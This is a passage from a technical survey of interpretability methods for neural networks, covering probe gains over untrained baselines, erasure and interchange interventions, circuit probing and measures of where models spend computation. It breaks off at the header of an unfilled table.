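Subtracting the untrained network's gain from the trained network's gain cancels the score of the baseline B, leaving Perf(R_T) − Perf(R_U), where R_T and R_U are the trained and untrained representations. The difference is the same whether B is a bag of words, the embedding layer or the full input, so a better baseline can't improve it. This also holds when the gain is measured in V-information or codelength. For the conditional gain, which compares a probe on B and the representation together with a probe on B alone, the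 subtraction cancels only the score of the probe on B alone. It leaves Perf([B; R_T]) − Perf([B; R_U]), which still depends on B because both joint probes take B as input.

The difference between the trained and untrained scores therefore doesn't show whether the network made the property easier to read than it was in the input. The trained DINOv3-B scores 0.25 higher than the untrained one, but both score below the pixels, by 0.085 and 0.335 respectively. For LuMamba on sleep, the trained network scores about 0.05 above band power, but the untrained one scores about 0.085 above it, so training gives no benefit (a difference of −0.035). Reporting the input, untrained and trained scores lets readers make both comparisons.

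The difference between trained and untrained scores is good evidence that training caused the advantage, which is the third claim in the first section. R_T and R_U also have the same number of dimensions, so their linear probes have the same number of weights, which avoids a problem with input baselines. The probes still need separately tuned penalties, and the comparison needs several random draws.

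The size of the gain also depends on how the random weights are chosen. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many rarely active features. They compared trained Pythia language models with the same models before training, and with models whose weights they had redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. On several measures, the redrawn models resembled the trained ones more closely than the models before training did. A twin that keeps the trained embeddings, like Voita and Titov's, isolates only the effect of training the upper layers.

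A positive difference doesn't show that the model uses the property. For example, shuffling LLaMA's weights removed the XORs, so they depend on what the model learned, but nobody showed that the model's output depends on them. A positive difference also doesn't show that training favoured this property in particular. Training might make many properties easier to read at once, for instance by keeping inputs further apart than random layers do.

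A difference of zero is just as easy to misread, because an untrained network performs the same operations as the trained one, only with random weights. Heap and colleagues similarly note that a random network may preserve or even amplify sparse structure in its input. Subtracting the untrained network's result removes whatever the architecture does with random weights, even if training produced the same computation. Suppose that training produces a layer with copies of x₁ and x₂ and a dedicated XOR unit, while the untrained layer has the same copies and the random unit h. A logistic probe gets 1 bit about XOR from either layer, so the difference is zero, even though training built a unit that computes XOR.

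## Does the model use what a probe gains?

A network can compute a feature that has no effect on its output. A probe's gain over any baseline can't show whether the feature has an effect, because the gain depends only on the inputs, the representations and the labels, not on what later layers do with the representations. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the property inside the network and see whether the output changes.

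### One feature that matters and one that doesn't

A hypothetical network's input includes four independent fair bits, x₁ to x₄. One of its layers has 100 units. The first unit, u, is +1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 if they match. The second, v, does the same for x₃ and x₄. The other 98 units hold unrelated features of the input, also +1 or −1. The network answers "yes" if u is positive and "no" otherwise, so v has no effect on the answer.

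The features u and v are both XORs, so a logistic probe gets 0 bits about either one from the input and 1 bit from the layer, a gain of 1 bit for each. The conditional gain, the average codelength gain and the average difference from an untrained twin are also the same for u and v, because swapping x₁ and x₂ with x₃ and x₄ turns one probing problem into the other. Rewiring the output to depend on v instead of u would not change any probe score.

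Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, describe the general case. A final linear layer with weights W computes WR. Any representation splits into a part that affects this product, R∥, and a part that W maps to zero, R⊥, so

WR = WR∥ + WR⊥ = WR∥.

A probe can read both parts. In the imagined network, u belongs to R∥ and v to R⊥. A blind spot like R⊥ must exist if the layer has more dimensions than the network has outputs. Language models usually have far more possible tokens than dimensions, so their final layer may have no exact blind spot. Even then, a feature that a probe can read can have a negligible effect on the output.

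### Properties the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode properties that their training task doesn't require. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help distinguish the three answers. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs. They repeated this for subject number and object number (singular or plural), then trained MLP probes to predict each property on a new set of sentences that included both of its values.

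The table gives probe accuracies in per cent for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states. Guessing scores 50%. The last two columns give the gain over a probe on a simpler network that was trained on the same data but only adds up word vectors. The simpler network is only a rough input baseline, since training also adjusted its word vectors.

| Property | Ordinary pairs | Property constant | Gain over word vectors, ordinary | Gain over word vectors, constant |
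|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Neither the accuracy nor the gain shows which networks could have benefited from the property. Across all four architectures, holding a property constant never lowered the probe's score by more than 2.6 points.

Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the averaging network started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even without pretrained vectors, holding tense constant made almost no difference (63.1% against 63.8%). In an artificial task where only the first letters of two strings mattered, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, and a probe could still detect whether it was there well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden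 states retained less of this information and did the task equally well.

These experiments show that training didn't reward the networks for encoding the property, but the output might still depend on it. For example, a network trained only on past-tense sentences might change its answer when the tense changes.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested sensitivity directly by removing a property from the representation. Their procedure has five steps:

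1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from R.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on. For a single direction w of length 1, this means replacing R with R − (w·R)w.
3. Train a new probe on the result and remove its directions too, until no linear probe does noticeably better than the majority guess.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered representation and measure how much its performance drops.
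5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original representation and compare the two drops.

In the imagined network, erasing u sets it to 0 for every input, so the network always answers "no" and is right half the time. Erasing v leaves its accuracy at 100%. Erasing a random direction does too, because it typically changes u by 0.1 or less, which is too little to change its sign. The test therefore separates two features that have the same gain.

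Elazar and colleagues applied it to the final layer of BERT. Before any erasure, BERT identified about 94% of the words correctly when they were visible in the input. The table shows probe accuracy and BERT's accuracy after erasure, in per cent.

| Property | Probe | Majority guess | Directions removed | BERT, random directions | BERT, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
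| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes identify phrase boundaries about 25 points more accurately than the majority guess, but erasing the boundary information doesn't hurt BERT's performance at this layer. For named entities, probes beat the majority guess by only 7 points, yet erasing the entity information lowers BERT's performance by 9 points more than random removal does.

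Elazar and colleagues report a rank correlation of only about 0.09 between probe accuracy and a property's importance to the model. Part of the mismatch comes from using raw accuracy, which is high for named entities because most words have the same label. Ranking the six properties by the probe's margin over the majority guess gives a correlation of 0.77 with BERT's loss of accuracy. This falls to about 0.5 if one first subtracts the loss caused by random removal. Six properties are too few for a firm estimate, but even a crude baseline seems to make probe scores a better guide to what the model uses, with clear exceptions.

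The layer where a probe reads a property best can differ from the layer where erasing that property matters most. When BERT predicted masked words from their context, probes could read coarse part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but erasing it did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12.

The dependency result is weak because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which would damage almost any computation. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that remove fewer dimensions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the class's average representation and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each erasure, with accuracy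 after random removal in brackets.

| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, repeated | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the repeat, the original method failed its own control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. The newer methods passed the control for all three. BERT therefore seems to depend on these properties, though much less than the first results suggested. Erasing coarse part of speech lowers performance by 4 to 7 points instead of 32. Random directions are also an easy control to pass, because a direction that separates classes often accounts for much more of the representation's variance than a random one.

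### What else erasure removes

If u and v in the imagined network instead agreed on 90% of inputs, the average representations for v = +1 and v = −1 would also differ along u, by 0.8 times as much as along v. Removing the direction between these averages by mean projection would shrink u from 1 to 0.12 on the inputs where the two features agree. u would keep its sign, but a little noise could flip it. If the network gave its answer as a probability, with a weight of 4 on u, its confidence on those inputs would fall from 98% to 62%. A researcher who saw this drop would wrongly conclude that the network uses v. The random control wouldn't expose the mistake, because removing random directions hardly changes u.

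*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen with trained probes even when the property's own features separate the labels perfectly. The proof covers classifiers that place the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If a correlated feature also separates those examples, giving it some weight increases that distance. The probe's direction therefore tilts towards the correlated feature, and removing that direction damages both features.

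They confirmed the problem on classifiers that had no reason to use the property, because its value was the same in every training example. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". If negation and contradiction were correlated at all in the data used for erasure, repeated erasure reduced the classifier to random guessing. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation. Stopping the erasure early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier was already more sensitive to the erased property than at the start when its accuracy began to fall.

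Erasure can also remove too little. Elazar and colleagues' method targets only what linear probes can read, and later layers can rebuild the property from what remains. When they erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Adversarial removal, which trains a network so that a probe on it fails, can also be incomplete. Kumar and colleagues found that it reduced the contradiction classifier's dependence on negation without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on three other datasets. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property, unless the erasure was complete.

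Researchers can use a second control to check whether erasure removed only the property. They give the true labels back to the network after erasure and retrain its output layer. If nothing else was removed, performance should recover. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiment on dependency labels, accuracy recovered to 96.8% after mean projection but only to 87.1% after the original method. This is good evidence that mean projection does less damage to other information, but it isn't conclusive, because the retrained layer may use the labels to make up for what was lost. A safer remedy is to estimate the directions on data where the property is independent of the features it might be confused with, though researchers can only balance features they have thought of.

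### Swapping a property between inputs

An interchange intervention replaces the property's value instead of deleting it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one location in the network stores the sum of the first two. The test works as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, say (4, 5, 6).
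2. Copy the state at the chosen location from the source run into the base run.
3. Let the base run finish and compare its output with the hypothesis, which here predicts (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.
4. Repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the output matches the prediction. In the original version of the imagined network, copying u from the source makes the answer match the source's u every time, so the accuracy is 100%. Copying v never changes the answer, so the answer matches the source's v half the time, by chance.

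Geiger and colleagues compared interchange interventions with probes on a BERT model they had trained for natural language inference on artificial sentences. One hypothesis was that BERT computes how the two sentences' object phrases are related (for instance, whether one is more general than the other) and uses the result in its answer. Probes could read this relation at nearly every location tested, and this remained true after subtracting the score on a control task. Interchange interventions on pairs of 1,000 examples singled out only a few locations, with the best result in the fourth layer above an adjective. So a gain over a control task also failed to distinguish places where the relation was merely readable from places where it affected the answer. However, the hypothesis held for only a subset of the examples, so even the best location only partly explains the model's answers.

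Copying a whole vector also copies every other feature in it. *Distributed alignment search*, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns which part of the vector to copy. It applies an invertible linear map A to the representation, replaces some of the resulting coordinates, and maps back:

R_new = A⁻¹[(I − D)A·R_base + D·A·R_source].

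The matrix D selects the coordinates to replace. Training adjusts A so that the network's output matches the hypothesis as often as possible, while the network stays fixed.

### When a swap succeeds too easily

Training the map makes it easier for a false hypothesis to pass the test. Suppose again that u and v agree on 90% of inputs, and a researcher hypothesises that the output depends on v. The search can learn to swap u instead. The output then follows the source's u, which equals the source's v in 90% of cases, so the hypothesis scores 90% although v has no effect. Testing only on source inputs where u and v differ would reduce the score to zero.

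The problem is much worse if the map can be non-linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some non-linear map aligns the two. One assumption is that every layer is injective, as discussed earlier for transformers. Each state then identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can rearrange the states to fit the algorithm.

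In their experiments, such maps worked even on networks that couldn't do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned. The hypothetical algorithm tracked the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. On the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. Flexible probes have long had the same problem, because they can learn the task themselves.

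Two of Sutter and colleagues' findings suggest that an interchange result is more convincing if the map is linear, works on new kinds of input and fails on an untrained version of the same model. Their non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from its training data. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and they followed the model's own progress more closely. Sutter and colleagues see the appeal of linear maps but can't formally justify preferring them, and even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself. They also cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which found that several different algorithms can fit the same network, so a successful interchange doesn't rule out other explanations.

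Another objection to both kinds of intervention is that they can create states that no real input produces, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that all natural states lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.4r from its centre. Grant and colleagues measured such shifts for three common methods, including distributed alignment search. They stress that a shift alone doesn't invalidate a result. It is harmless if later layers don't respond to it, as with v in the imagined network. It is misleading if it activates pathways that the network never uses on real inputs, because the output may then change as predicted for reasons unrelated to normal operation.

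### Do gains and causal tests agree?

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) paired a probe with an erasure test for each of 63 standard features of brain recordings, such as the power in a frequency band. It tested every feature in three models on five clinical tasks, for a total of 945 combinations. Probes could read the feature in 847 of them. In 648 of those, erasing the feature significantly reduced performance, and by more than removing a random subspace did. In the other 199, probes could read the feature, but the test didn't show that the model used it.

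The model therefore appeared to use about three quarters of the readable features. Both counts are uncertain. Many of these features probably overlap, so erasing one may remove part of another and make the 648 too high. Any small effects that the test missed would make the 199 too high. To count as readable, a feature's probe had to beat only probes trained on shuffled or random targets, not an input baseline. Each feature is a fixed formula applied to the recording, so the study shows how often a readable feature matters, but not whether a gain over an input baseline would have predicted which ones do.

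*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* found a sharper disagreement. Its probes predicted whether patching would succeed, with an average AUC of 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then built a direction for each question from the averages of its successful and unsuccessful states. When the model answered without written reasoning, rotating its last state to that direction raised accuracy from 46% to 85%. Using a single direction averaged over all questions in a task left accuracy at 46%.

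The probe reads a direction shared by many questions, but the directions that changed the answer were specific to each question. This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Finding the question-specific directions requires knowing which states lead to the right answer, so these directions may simply contain that answer. The shared direction failed, but it replaced the state's original direction entirely, so a smaller change might still have an effect.

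One can compare gains over Garg's input baselines with the results of interventions in the original studies. The two agree for Othello-GPT, where the probe for relative colours has a large gain and intervening along its direction changes the predicted moves. But the probes that Chen and colleagues used to steer Llama-2-Chat had negative gains. A model can respond to a property that is just as easy to read from the words, so the lack of a gain is not evidence that the model doesn't use the property. Steering shows only that the output responds to the added direction, which may be stronger than anything a real conversation produces.

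## Which measurements could show where a model spends computation?

Erasure and interchange tests can show that a model's output depends on a property, but they don't measure how much computation went into producing it. Spending computation on a feature can mean at least three things:

- *Parameters*: the weights, neurons or layers that produce the feature.
- *Work on an input*: the depth or the number of components that the network needs in order to process a particular input.
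- *Training effort*: the data or training steps that it took to learn the feature.

The number of parameters a task takes, the work done on each input, and the training needed to learn the task can differ greatly. A large lookup table takes many parameters, but each input uses only one entry. The formula (a² + b) mod 113 takes three operations to evaluate, but a transformer may need thousands of passes through its training data to learn it. Work on an input also needs a careful definition because an ordinary transformer runs every layer on every token, so researchers try to measure how much of the network the output depends on.

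### Four tests for a measure

The problems with probe gains in the earlier sections suggest four tests for any measure of the computation spent on a feature:

- *Copying*: the measure is zero for a feature that the input already supplies.
- *Random weights*: it is zero for a feature that becomes readable only as a by-product of random weights.
- *Function*: it credits the function that the network computes, and not another function that became readable as a result.
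- *Comparison*: its values for different targets are on the same scale, so that twice the value means twice the computation.

A gain over the full input passes the copying test but fails the next two, because random units can make XOR readable and a layer with an AND unit has the same gains as one with an XOR unit.

The function test rules out any measure that stays the same under invertible linear changes of coordinates, including every score from an unpenalised linear probe. The first layer holds x₁, x₂ and AND, and the second holds x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND. An invertible linear map turns one into the other, so these measures can't show which unit the network has. To pass, a measure has to depend on individual units or weights. The test concerns only combinations that the probe forms. If the model's next layer computed x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND, the model would compute XOR there.

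Copying can also require parameters, since an attention head needs them to move a value from one token to another. But those parameters don't produce the feature.

### Gains from one layer to the next

The obvious way to locate a computation with probes is to subtract the score of the layer just below. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, define a plain and a conditional version:

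local gain of layer i = Acc(Rᵢ) − Acc(Rᵢ₋₁)

local conditional gain of layer i = Acc([Rᵢ; Rᵢ₋₁]) − Acc(Rᵢ₋₁)

The plain local gains add up to the top layer's gain over the embeddings, so they split that gain among the layers. To compare tasks, Kunz and Kuhlmann set negative conditional gains to zero, then divide each layer's gain by the new total. If four layers have conditional gains of 6, 3, −1 and 1 points, their shares are 60%, 30%, 0% and 10%.

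They applied this to seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language, with four targets. Two were part-of-speech tags, one for words that carry their most frequent tag and one for words that carry a different tag. The other two were the positions of a word's grammatical parent and grandparent in the sentence. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Target | Layer with the highest accuracy | Layer with the largest conditional gain | Share of gain from layers 1 to 3 |
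|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Other tags | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore a poor guide to where the information became readable. For the less frequent tags, accuracy peaks around layer 6, but the largest gain comes in layer 1 or 2. Kunz and Kuhlmann expected these tags to emerge later than the frequent ones, but by this measure the tags don't. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the features that help most with these tasks are surprisingly shallow.

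The first layer is also where information from other words first arrives. A probe can benefit from that even if the layer only collects neighbouring words, as the random layers in Voita and Titov's version of ELMo did. Local gains therefore fail the random-weights test, and they pass the copying test only for values that were already at the same position. Repeating the experiment on untrained BERT models would show how much of the early gain depends on training.

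The shares also show only where a gain occurs, not how large it is. A task with a total gain of 2 points and one with a total gain of 20 can have identical shares. Setting negative gains to zero adds a bias, because random errors in layers that contribute nothing then count only when they are positive. The results also varied a lot between models. For the most frequent tags, layer 1 supplied 44% of the gain in Finnish and none in German or Turkish. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, let information skip layers.

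### Searching for the weights that compute a feature

Circuit probing starts from the weights instead of the activations. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, apply it to one attention or MLP block at a time. Each block adds a vector, its update, to the representation that passes through the network. The method works as follows:

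1. Choose a variable that the model might compute, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural.
2. Freeze the weights and train a mask that switches the block's neurons on or off. Training rewards masks whose updates are similar for inputs with the same value of the variable and different for the rest, and it penalises every neuron that stays on.
3. Check whether the remaining neurons, the *circuit*, separate the values. A classifier receives one example update for each value and assigns every new input to the most similar example.
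4. Switch off the circuit, leave the rest of the model on, and measure how the output changes.

Lepori and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute (a² + b) mod 113, which requires a² but not b². Linear and MLP probes still decoded b² with 100% accuracy. The model has a separate vector for each input number, and a linear probe can use these vectors as a lookup table for any function of the number. Circuit probing reached only 54.9% accuracy on b², where chance is 50%. Two numbers share each square, so a classifier that only recognises the number in its example is right half the time.

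The model memorised its training examples long before it could handle new ones. Accuracy on new examples rose slowly until epoch 10,000 and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500. The ordinary probes decoded a² perfectly almost from the start. Circuit probing's accuracy rose gradually and exceeded 90% before epoch 10,000, which fits a circuit that forms during training. The method found no working circuit in the nearly random early model, so it passed the random-weights test there. A larger network gives the search more neurons to choose from and more chances to succeed by luck, so it would be sensible to run the same search on an untrained network with the same architecture.

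Switching off circuits can also separate computations that erasure can't. Another model learned two tasks, the first needing a mod 29 and b mod 31, and the second needing a mod 29 and c mod 23. Switching off the circuit for a reduced accuracy on both tasks to below 4%. Switching off the circuit for b reduced it to 3.2% on the first task and 28.1% on the second, while switching off the circuit for c reduced it to 48% on the first and 4.8% on the second. Erasing any of these variables from the activations with LEACE reduced accuracy on both tasks to below 5%.

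The two-bit example also gives the right results if the copied bits bypass the block and the block's update comes only from the AND unit. The update is then 1 for the input 11 and 0 for the other three inputs, so it separates AND perfectly. It can't separate XOR or x₁, because 00 and 10 differ in both and receive the same update. But a value that a block fetches from another token would count as the block's computation, so the copying test again has an exception for values from other positions.

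In GPT-2 Small, Lepori and colleagues found circuits in the attention block of layer 6 that track whether a subject is singular or plural. Switching them off made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", or between "himself" and "themselves". Switching off equally large random sets of other neurons did no harm. They found no circuit for the choice between "is" and "are" in GPT-2 Medium, but they caution that the method can't prove that a real model doesn't compute a variable.

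Step 4 is also informative only if step 3 succeeds. Switching off the supposed circuit for b² destroyed the arithmetic model's performance, even though those neurons didn't compute b². The method doesn't measure how much computation a feature takes, either. One could count the neurons in a feature's circuit, but the count depends on the strength of the penalty, and a neuron that serves several features would count in full for each.

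### How much of a representation a feature takes up

The share of its representation that a network devotes to a feature might indicate how much computation the network does for that feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether this share reflects a feature's role. Their measure, reverse predictivity for a single feature, is the share of the representation's variance that a linear regression on the feature's value explains.

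A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), describes an MLP trained to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The hard feature needs a larger network, more data and more training. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer read both in the same way, yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance just before the output and the hard one for about 5%.

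The share of variance therefore ranks the features almost in reverse order of how much computation they require. It fails the copying test because the easy feature is a copy of an input. It also fails the random-weights test, because the easy feature already accounts for some of the variance in the untrained network, where a probe could decode it with at least 98% accuracy.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Another part arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spread the feature's variance over different patterns. Counting every pattern of the four relevant inputs as part of the hard feature removed the rest of the gap, but only in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

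Other influences have even less to do with computation. Features that are common in the training data take up more variance than rare ones, and features that a transformer outputs early take up more than those it outputs later. Architecture can reverse the bias toward easy features. In networks trained to output an object's colour, texture and shape, colour was always the easiest to learn. Colour took up the most variance in plain convolutional networks, but shape took up the most in ResNets, which have residual connections.

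The share also fails the function test, as the two-bit example shows. In a layer with x₁, x₂ and an XOR unit, the copied bit x₁ accounts for exactly a third of the variance. XOR, which the network computes, also accounts for a third, and so does AND, which no unit computes.

A feature with a small share can still be important to the model. Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer about either feature by moving the representation along that feature's direction, and the hard feature needed a smaller shift. The 2025 paper uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a program calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, as an extreme case of a computation that the patterns in a representation don't reveal.

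### Counting the parameters that matter

The *local learning coefficient* is a way to estimate how many of a network's parameters effectively matter. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors, and λ is the coefficient. Suppose the loss near the minimum is a sum of k squares, one for each of k weights. Each of these weights can move by about √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(k/2), and λ = k/2 regardless of how many other weights have no effect on the loss.

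A feature-targeted version of the coefficient replaces the model's loss with the mean squared change in the feature's value. It then reflects how many parameters the feature depends on, which is close to the first meaning of spending.

An exploratory experiment estimated this coefficient for directions in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. The average was 60.7 for 500 features from a sparse autoencoder and 21.9 for 500 random directions. A single cut-off classified 996 of the 1,000 directions correctly. Among the features, the coefficient correlated at 0.47 with how much removing the feature changed the output. One of the experimenters' explanations is that models devote more parameters to features that matter more. Another is that some autoencoder features approximate the model's real features poorly and score low on both measures.

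It isn't obvious why random directions score lower. A random direction mixes many features, so it could depend on more parameters, and the experimenters hadn't been sure which result to expect. The estimates also required hand-picked settings, and a reader reported that earlier versions of the estimator gave clearly wrong values in some cases. Tests on small networks with known coefficients would help check the estimates.

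Even exact values would fail two of the tests. In the two-bit layer with the AND unit, suppose copying x₁ and x₂ takes no weights. The coefficient for x₁ is then zero, as it should be. But every change to the AND unit's weights changes the XOR readout, x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND, by −2 times the change in AND. The squared change is four times as large, which rescales ε but leaves the coefficient λ the same. AND and XOR therefore have the same coefficient, although the network has a unit only for AND.

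The measure fails the random-weights test on the random unit from the section on untrained networks, h = max(0, 0.3 + 0.7x₁ − 1.2x₂). The unit is active only when x₂ is 0, so small changes to the weight on x₂ don't change its output. Small changes to the bias or the weight on x₁ do change it, and the coefficient is 1 although the unit is untrained. The measure is better for comparing features, because the coefficient has the same meaning for every feature.

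### Work on a particular input

Three recent methods measure how hard a model works on an input, but not which features it works on.

Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, measure how much new information each hidden state contains. They insert a layer that compresses the hidden state hₜ into a code zₜ, and they train a predictor to guess zₜ from the earlier codes. The score at step t is

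KL( q(zₜ | hₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) ),

where q is the distribution that the layer derives from the current state and p is the predictor's guess. Training minimises this score together with the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, so the codes keep only information that helps with later tokens.

In the first experiment, models were trained on four kinds of sequence: memorised sequences, output from memorised automata, random tokens, and output from new automata whose rules the model had to infer from the sequence. An automaton is a set of states with labelled transitions between them. Only the new automata gave a high score. Next-token loss was highest for random tokens, which have no rules to infer.

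More complex automata, measured by the number of bits needed to describe them, also gave higher scores. An automaton with 8 states, 20 transitions and 4 tokens from a vocabulary of 16 takes about 171 bits. The partial correlation between description length and score, controlling for next-token loss, was 0.37. For maths problems in Llama 3.2 3B, the partial correlation between difficulty and score was only 0.079, so difficulty accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variation.

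The score fails a version of the copying test. It rises when a random sequence appears twice, because the hidden states must carry the first copy forward for the model to predict the second. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The opposite error also seems possible, because a long calculation that the model has memorised scores low however many steps it takes. The score is a better measure of what a model infers from its context than of computation in general.

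In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measure how many of a model's internal connections are needed to produce an output. One such connection is what an attention head carries from one token to another. They start at the output and trace back through every connection whose vector is larger than a threshold, then run the model with only this *trace*. The error is the total variation distance between the new and original predictions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. *Computation density* is the area under the curve when the error is plotted against the fraction of connections in the trace. If the error is 0.8 with no connections, 0.4 with half of them and 0 with all of them, the density is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

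In 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, the error fell roughly linearly as the trace grew, so most outputs needed a large part of the network. Texts that needed dense computation in one model tended to need it in others, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. Rarer words needed denser computation, and more context reduced the density in three of the five models tested for this.

Kervadec and colleagues require the trace to reproduce the whole probability distribution, whereas many pruning studies check only whether the model still completes its task. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict with earlier work that removed most of a model's neurons with little loss. A trace with about 30% of OLMo 2 7B's connections was often enough to reproduce the most likely token. Density also depends on how well the threshold picks out the important connections, so a better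 method could yield smaller traces. One could adapt the method to a particular feature by counting the connections that a probe's prediction needs, but even a feature copied from the input would need some connections.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the token the model was about to predict but had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and doesn't compute intermediate results for later use.

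They also calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect eₗ:

d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ.

If the effects in layers 1 to 4 are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the depth score d, which is the average layer number weighted by effect, is 20/10 = 2. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of steps in multi-step questions. Each level had only 20 questions, but other tests in the paper supported the same conclusion. However, smaller models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps, so fixed depth isn't inevitable in transformers.

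The findings on density and depth are compatible, because a rare word may need more connections without needing later layers. Anyone claiming that a model does more computation on one input than on another should therefore say which measure they used. Neither measure can show what the extra computation is for, and both count connections or layers that only copy information from one place to another.

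Layer numbers are also hard to compare between models. Csordás and colleagues used the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict those of a 14-billion-parameter one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model seems to spread similar computations over more layers, so a feature that takes six layers to compute in the larger model may take three in a smaller one.

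### Training effort

Researchers can find when a feature appears during training by probing checkpoints, the copies of the model saved along the way. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probes 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B. It defines a feature's *onset* as the first checkpoint at which probe accuracy, averaged over all layers, is at least 70%.

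The probes had to distinguish between the two sentences in a pair. In one set, the moral difference came from a single word ("betrayed" or "greeted"). In another, it depended on context, such as whether someone lied to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The last column gives the accuracy of a TF-IDF classifier on the words alone.

| Property | Onset (steps) | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
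|---|---|---|---|
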